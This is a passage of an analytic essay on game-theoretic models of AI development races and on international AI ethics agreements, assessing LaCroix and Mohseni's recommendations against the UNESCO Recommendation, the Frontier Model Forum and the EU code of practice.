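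Developers in Han and colleagues' model meet in pairs and need a fixed number of rounds to reach a large prize. Safe developers pay a cost each round. Unsafe ones pay nothing and move *v* times as fast, but with probability *p*<sub>r</sub> they lose everything they have earned. A third type starts safe and then copies its rival's move from the previous round. A regulator may also catch unsafe developers, who then earn nothing for that round.

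When the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe ones also share it and get it *v* times sooner, but they keep it only with probability 1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>. A pair therefore does better by being safe when *p*<sub>r</sub> is above 1 − 1/*v*. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so copying favours unsafe behaviour, and safety spreads only when *p*<sub>r</sub> is above 1 − 1/(3*v*).

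If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these boundaries are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development earns more on average, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm. Between 33% and 78%, developers would all earn more by being safe, yet the population becomes unsafe. Above 78%, the fear of losing everything keeps developers safe. With more than two developers, the middle region grows until it replaces the safe one, because a single unsafe competitor is enough to win.

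In Han and colleagues' model, regulators should sometimes tolerate a 30% chance of disaster, a result that deserves some suspicion. They reach it because they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. Their results for short races still hold when the participants in a race share the damage, but their welfare measure leaves out people outside the race, who are the people Askell and colleagues worry about.

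In long races, the income from each round matters more than the final prize. Safe and conditionally safe developers then usually do well, and monitoring matters more than speed. Han and colleagues also find cases where developers are more cautious than is good for them.

### Is there really a race?

All the race models assume that coming first is worth a lot. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the payoff from winning exceeds the payoff from a rival's safe win by exactly the enmity *e*, so *e* also measures first-mover advantage, and the risk falls as *e* shrinks. Askell and colleagues concede that this advantage may not exist, because late entrants can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business research finds that they often do better. Askell and colleagues respond that they are analysing pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

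The models also assume that safety slows developers down, but it sometimes speeds them up, because customers want products that work. OpenAI gives the example of a car without working brakes, which nobody would pay much for. Askell and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that money spent on responsible development speeds up a project less than the same money spent elsewhere. This seems reasonable for a company that has already done all the safety work that pays for itself. It is much less obvious that a model should subtract every unit of safety from performance, as Armstrong and colleagues do.

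A deeper disagreement concerns whether developers' private interests conflict with the common interest at all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. A simplified version shows what is at stake. Let winning safely be worth 1, and let losing the race or suffering a catastrophe be worth 0. If both states race, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 0.425. A state that races alone expects 0.85, and one that pauses alone gets 0. If both pause, each keeps its present situation, and the value of that determines the game:

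| Value of a joint pause | What kind of game it is |
|---|---|
| Below 0.425 | No dilemma: both states prefer racing to a joint pause |
| Between 0.425 and 0.85 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 0.85 | Stag hunt: each state wants to pause if the other does |

If the risk of catastrophe were 50%, the boundaries would drop to 0.25 and 0.5.

Some critics of race models hold the view in the top row. They argue that AI promises such large benefits that most developers would press ahead even without rivals, and that developers already have good reason to be careful because they would suffer in a catastrophe too. This is a fair objection to the claim that competition alone explains the pace of AI. The problem remains, though, because a developer can collect most of the profit from a risk while bearing only a small part of the harm.

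The position of Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, is closer to the bottom row. In a conventional arms race one side can pull ahead and win, but *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) argues that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) adds that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* builds on this argument. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, objects that the prisoner's dilemma case for racing rests on an unstated assumption about how bad it would be to lose control of AI.

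A reader of *AI as a Trojan horse race* replied that a state that loses to a rival is still at the rival's mercy if the rival's AI does what the rival wants. That is correct, and it explains why a state wouldn't pause alone, which is worth 0 in the example above. But whether the state would join a pause its rival had already begun depends on how likely catastrophe is and how much the state values the present, and people disagree widely about both.

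The kind of game also affects how much harm race talk can do. In a stag hunt, hearing that a rival is racing can start a race that neither state wanted, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a state races whatever it hears about its rival. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warn of dangers from the race narrative as well as from an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater risk of conflict. The modellers largely accept this worry. Askell and colleagues warn that adversarial rhetoric can be self-fulfilling, as can treating companies as if they cared only about profit, and Han and colleagues say that future models should include the effects of rhetoric.

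Newer work also finds that rivals' behaviour matters a great deal. As its title indicates, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to being behind, much as *Racing to the Precipice* predicts for weak teams that know their own capability. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies share the danger created by the most advanced AI. When that danger is high relative to profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop, as in a stag hunt. If companies can't reliably see whether the others have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that another will quit first.

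## The paper's advice on AI agreements and how it has held up

LaCroix and Mohseni end with five recommendations for people who draft AI ethics agreements: keep the cost of cooperating low, work in small and decentralised groups, make participation voluntary, judge the risks of failure accurately, and don't combine many proposals. The advice on cost and group size and part of the advice on risk come from their model. They don't simulate voluntary participation or combined proposals, so their advice on those rests on argument.

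"The Tragedy of the AI Commons" applies its advice to the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, was drafting at the time. The paper finds little reason to expect the Recommendation to work much better than the 84 sets of principles that preceded it.

### Cheap agreements

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. It is a single global text with four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, so it goes against the advice on group size and on combining proposals. The states agreed to it anyway, probably because agreeing required very little of them.

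LaCroix and Mohseni treat a state that ratifies the Recommendation as cooperating and one that doesn't as defecting, but UNESCO recommendations don't need ratification. The General Conference votes on the text and then invites all members to apply it, so no state had to decide separately whether to accept a burden. Governments that already practised mass surveillance joined the others in adopting the text, which says that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring.

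The model does not capture this problem because it treats a norm's cost and its protection as separate numbers, so lowering the cost leaves the protection unchanged. That is sometimes realistic, for example when a shared testing tool lowers the cost of a safety check without weakening it. But the easiest way to lower the cost of an agreement is to require less, which can also reduce the protection it gives.

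The preprint acknowledges in a footnote that declarations that demand little can be dishonest and that a burden on joining can keep out free-riders, which conflicts somewhat with the advice to lower burdens. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a stated commitment is informative only if it reliably accompanies the right behaviour, so it needs to be burdensome or hard to fake. A gazelle shows its agility by jumping high in front of a predator, whereas a harmless frog can copy the bright colours of a poisonous one. Signing a declaration is more like the frog's colours, and accepting an independent audit is more like the jump. Rosenstock adds that a burdensome signal might be incompatible with competitive success.

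In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi distinguishes soft law that leads towards binding rules from soft law that replaces them. He looks for a review or expiry clause, a timeline for a binding successor, duties for identifiable actors, and some monitoring, and he finds none of the four in UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation. He is too harsh on monitoring, because under the Recommendation states should monitor and evaluate their own policies, and UNESCO should develop tools to help them. Dozens of countries have since taken up one of these tools, an assessment of how ready their laws and institutions are for AI. That is more than most declarations achieve, but a readiness assessment doesn't show that any developer changed its behaviour, and a state that does badly faces no penalty.

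LaCroix and Mohseni also argue that once an agreement has a critical mass of supporters, joining becomes more attractive. In their model, this is true only up to a point. In groups of five that need three cooperators, the benefit of joining peaks when half the population cooperates, so people have less reason to join an agreement with 80% support than one with 50% support.

### Small groups and outsiders

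The advice on group size rests on the chance that one member's choice is decisive, which usually falls as groups grow. In discussing policy, LaCroix and Mohseni give a different explanation, that cooperation spreads as people see other groups succeed. Nobody in the model responds to other groups' success, so the model gives no evidence for this explanation, though the result on group size still holds.

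A more serious objection is that a group's success doesn't protect its members from other groups' failures. With 20 groups of five that each need three cooperators, a cost of 0.1 and a perceived expected loss of 0.5, the population settles at 76% cooperators, and about 91% of groups reach the threshold. But one failed group might bring the loss on everyone, for example if a single lab lost control of a dangerous system. All 20 groups would then have to succeed to avoid the loss, and the chance of that is only about 14%.

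People's incentives would also change, because a person's cooperation would matter only if their own group was one cooperator short of its threshold and the other 19 groups had all reached theirs. With these numbers, cooperating would lower a person's expected payoff whatever share of the population cooperated, so cooperation would die out from any starting point. Splitting people into small groups therefore helps them only if each group's danger depends only on what that group does.

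In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) object to applying climate-style models to AI at all. They argue that climate models assume everyone shares the risk, while in AI the winner often takes most of the gains and each developer faces more of its own risk. The point about risk partly supports LaCroix and Mohseni. Han, Leibo and colleagues think many of the worst harms may fall first on a system's developers and immediate users, which is roughly what a model with separate losses for each group assumes. But LaCroix and Mohseni's model has no prize for the winner, so the point about gains counts against it.

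The Frontier Model Forum is a small industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and in 2025 the members announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This looks like a success for the paper's advice, although sharing a warning about a vulnerability takes little effort and helps the company that receives it. The Forum hasn't tested whether a small group can sustain a more demanding norm, because it doesn't set a common pace of development or fine members that cut corners, and it can't bind companies that never joined.

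Small size may not be enough by itself. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities can look after a shared resource under certain conditions. Small groups are one, but the list also includes clear boundaries, the capacity to monitor members, and penalties that rise with repeated offences. The LaCroix and Mohseni model contains only the first of these. (Dasdan, whose subject is also the tragedy of AI governance, cites both of the earlier papers on AI competition but not theirs.)

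### From researchers to states, and to one lab

The model's population consists of individual researchers, but the UNESCO example replaces them with states. If all 193 states form a single group, they succeed or fail together, and a state that defects always ends up ahead of those that cooperate by whatever it saved by not complying. If states copy those that earn more, cooperation would then disappear, however easy the norm is to follow or however serious the risk seems. In the model, cooperators can earn more on average only if there are many separate groups.

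LaCroix and Mohseni recognise that UNESCO's membership is neither small nor decentralised. They propose that UNESCO set a framework and let each state decide how to carry it out, much as Canada divides power between levels of government. This could make the norms easier to follow and create smaller groups within each state. But the arrangement doesn't help with harm that crosses borders, and some states are outside the framework. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, left UNESCO at the end of 2018, so it was not among the members that adopted the Recommendation. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

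The opposite case is a lab acting alone, as a group of one. The model's results are most favorable to cooperation here, because cooperating is worthwhile whenever the perceived expected loss exceeds the cost. If a lab delays training its next AI system by a few weeks to improve its security, for example, the model implies that the delay is worthwhile if it costs the lab less than the loss the lab expects it to prevent, whatever other labs do.

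*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) suggests why such a delay might achieve little for everyone else. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint doesn't slow the race, because every other lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Three racing labs complete the AI takeoff period in 18 months, while a common rule on the share of resources they put into research would stretch it to 69 months. These figures come from an illustrative calibration, so the gap between them matters more than either number. The delay could still be worthwhile for the lab itself, since better security protects its own systems. In the LaCroix and Mohseni model, a group of one has only this kind of private benefit.

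### Letting people choose their partners

The model sorts people into groups at random, so the third recommendation can't come from the simulations. LaCroix and Mohseni argue that if people can choose whom to work with, cooperators will find each other, succeed more often and set an example.

A small extension of the model supports them. Suppose a fraction *a* of people join groups made up entirely of their own type, and the rest are sorted at random as before. Cooperation then spreads when

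*rm* × [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *P*] > *c*,

where *P* is still the chance of being pivotal in a random group. In groups of 20 that need ten cooperators, with a perceived expected loss of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, random sorting gives cooperation no chance. If *a* is above 20%, cooperation spreads from any starting point. Partner choice can therefore make up for large groups, and the authors could have made more of it.

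But the same sorting also puts defectors together in groups that all fail. In the model, only the defectors suffer from those failures. If careless developers can harm everyone, a club of careful ones does much less good. The club may also attract mainly companies that would have behaved well without it.

When companies can choose which group to join, they can also look for the weakest rules. Floridi argues that if AI bodies overlap and none ranks above the others, powerful companies and states can pick whichever suits them. He rejects, for AI, the case for many overlapping centres of governance, which he associates with Ostrom. Such arrangements work when participants have compatible goals and shared monitoring with graduated sanctions, and he thinks AI governance has neither. His objection applies to decentralised groups as much as to voluntary ones.

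### Accurate warnings or alarming ones

The fourth recommendation is to judge the risks and consequences of failure accurately. The model's result is slightly different. Cooperation does better when people *believe* the expected loss is high, whether that belief is accurate or exaggerated, because nobody in the model ever finds out how large the danger was.

LaCroix and Mohseni suggest that overstating the consequences may do less harm than understating them, since failing to cooperate when it matters is worse than cooperating when it doesn't. Whether this holds depends on how much the norm reduces payoffs. If cooperating reduces a participant's payoff by 0.1 and prevents an expected loss of 0.5 when the danger is real, it is worthwhile only when the chance of real danger is above 20%. If it reduces the payoff by 0.4, that chance must be above 80%, and a false alarm becomes a serious mistake.

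The argument also treats each warning as if it were the only one. Floridi claims that repeated urgent warnings lose their effect when no action follows, and he cites psychological research from 1984 on how people stop responding to warnings. Unlike in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the danger he describes is real every time. People stop listening because they have learnt that the institutions raising the alarm won't act on it. His argument therefore counts only indirectly against exaggerated warnings, though these seem at least as likely to end with nothing happening.

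A rough calculation shows how false alarms could undo the benefit of raising concern. Suppose a group of five needs three cooperators, and cooperating means giving up 10% of what one has. Cooperation can then spread only if people expect to lose more than about 27% of what they have when too few cooperate. If a campaign raises the perceived loss to 50% and each false alarm then cuts it by a fifth, three false alarms bring it below 26%, and cooperation can no longer spread.

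Competitors have a further reason to doubt each other's warnings, since a rival's alarm may be an attempt to slow them down. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026), two labs each receive private evidence of danger and must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other lab their evidence. Disclosing evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in everything the labs share. This is fairly direct evidence, at least in theory, against overstating risk to a competitor. In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. The labs can also get stuck with thresholds for action so high that even compelling warnings don't lead them to act together, because each fears losing its position.

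Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that makes everyone more worried. In its winner-takes-all race, coming second is worth almost nothing, so higher perceived damage barely reduces the pressure to move first and under some beliefs increases it. A warning shot helps if it is bad enough to make governments change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for harm. Higher perceived damage has the opposite effect in the LaCroix and Mohseni model because its players gain nothing by being first.

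"The Tragedy of the AI Commons" makes more modest practical suggestions for the fourth recommendation, and these hold up better. They are to teach AI ethics and safety more widely and to consult both experts and the public, since each group may overlook dangers the other takes seriously. UNESCO consulted both while drafting its text.

### One proposal or several

The case against combining proposals is that nobody can be more likely to follow a whole set of norms than to follow the hardest one in it. If a company has an 80% chance of accepting each of five norms, and the decisions are independent, it has a 33% chance of accepting all five. If companies that accept one norm always accept the rest, the chance stays at 80%. Bundling therefore reduces acceptance more when different companies object to different norms than when the same companies object to all of them.

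LaCroix and Mohseni never simulate a bundle of norms, but their model can favour one. Suppose two norms each protect against a separate loss, and groups of five need three cooperators. Anyone who joins the combined agreement bears the cost of both norms, and a group with fewer than three cooperators suffers both losses.

| Agreement | Cost | Perceived expected loss | Cooperation grows when cooperators make up |
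|---|---|---|---|
| First norm alone | 0.02 | 0.3 | 12% to 88% |
| Second norm alone | 0.15 | 0.2 | no share |
| Both together | 0.17 | 0.5 | 39% to 61% |

The second norm fails alone but can survive when tied to the first. Tying them together makes the first norm harder to start, and it settles at 61% support instead of 88%. Negotiators do something like this when they combine a rule people want with one they would rather avoid. LaCroix and Mohseni are right that a single modest norm is easier to start, but it doesn't follow that the difficult norms will come later.

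The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, let companies sign its three chapters separately. The chapters cover transparency, copyright, and, for the most capable models, safety and security. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it. xAI probably would not have signed a single document, but the separate chapters made no difference to Meta. This is weak evidence for the recommendation because it comes from only one company.

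### Compliance, fines and monitoring

Unlike the agreements in the model, the EU code is backed by law. The EU's AI Act already requires companies to do much of what the code describes, and signing is one way to show that they comply. A company that doesn't sign a chapter still has the legal duty and must show compliance another way. The Act allows fines on providers of the AI models the code covers of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and enforcement powers begin in August 2026.

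LaCroix and Mohseni leave out both rewards and punishments, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Adding a punishment is easy. If defectors expect to lose an extra amount *F* in fines, cooperation spreads when

*rm* × *P* + *F* > *c*.

In groups of 20 that need ten cooperators, with the same perceived loss of 0.5 and cost of 0.1, an expected fine of 2% of the endowment lets cooperation grow when cooperators make up between about 42% and 53% of the population. An expected fine of 10% lets it grow from any starting point, regardless of group size. The expected fine is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a large penalty has little effect if nobody enforces it.

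The footnote cites evidence, some of it from the treaty protecting the ozone layer, that rewards promote cooperation better than punishments do. Another footnote warns that hard law alone would probably fail too. Neither point justifies leaving incentives out of the advice, because in this model a modest penalty can increase cooperation more than halving group size does.

Penalties require monitoring, because people who sign may not comply. LaCroix and Mohseni openly assume that they will, and took up the question in their companion manuscript. Floridi expects that, without enforcement, companies will sign because they lose nothing by joining and look bad if they refuse, and will then change as little as they can. He compares this with a contested 2002 finding by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway that countries that ratify human rights treaties sometimes have worse records afterwards.

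Better monitoring might not help at first. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, cites a model in which firms decide when to stop a dangerous race. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse at first, because a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped has less to lose by waiting for the rival to stop first. Stopping becomes self-enforcing only once detection is fast enough.
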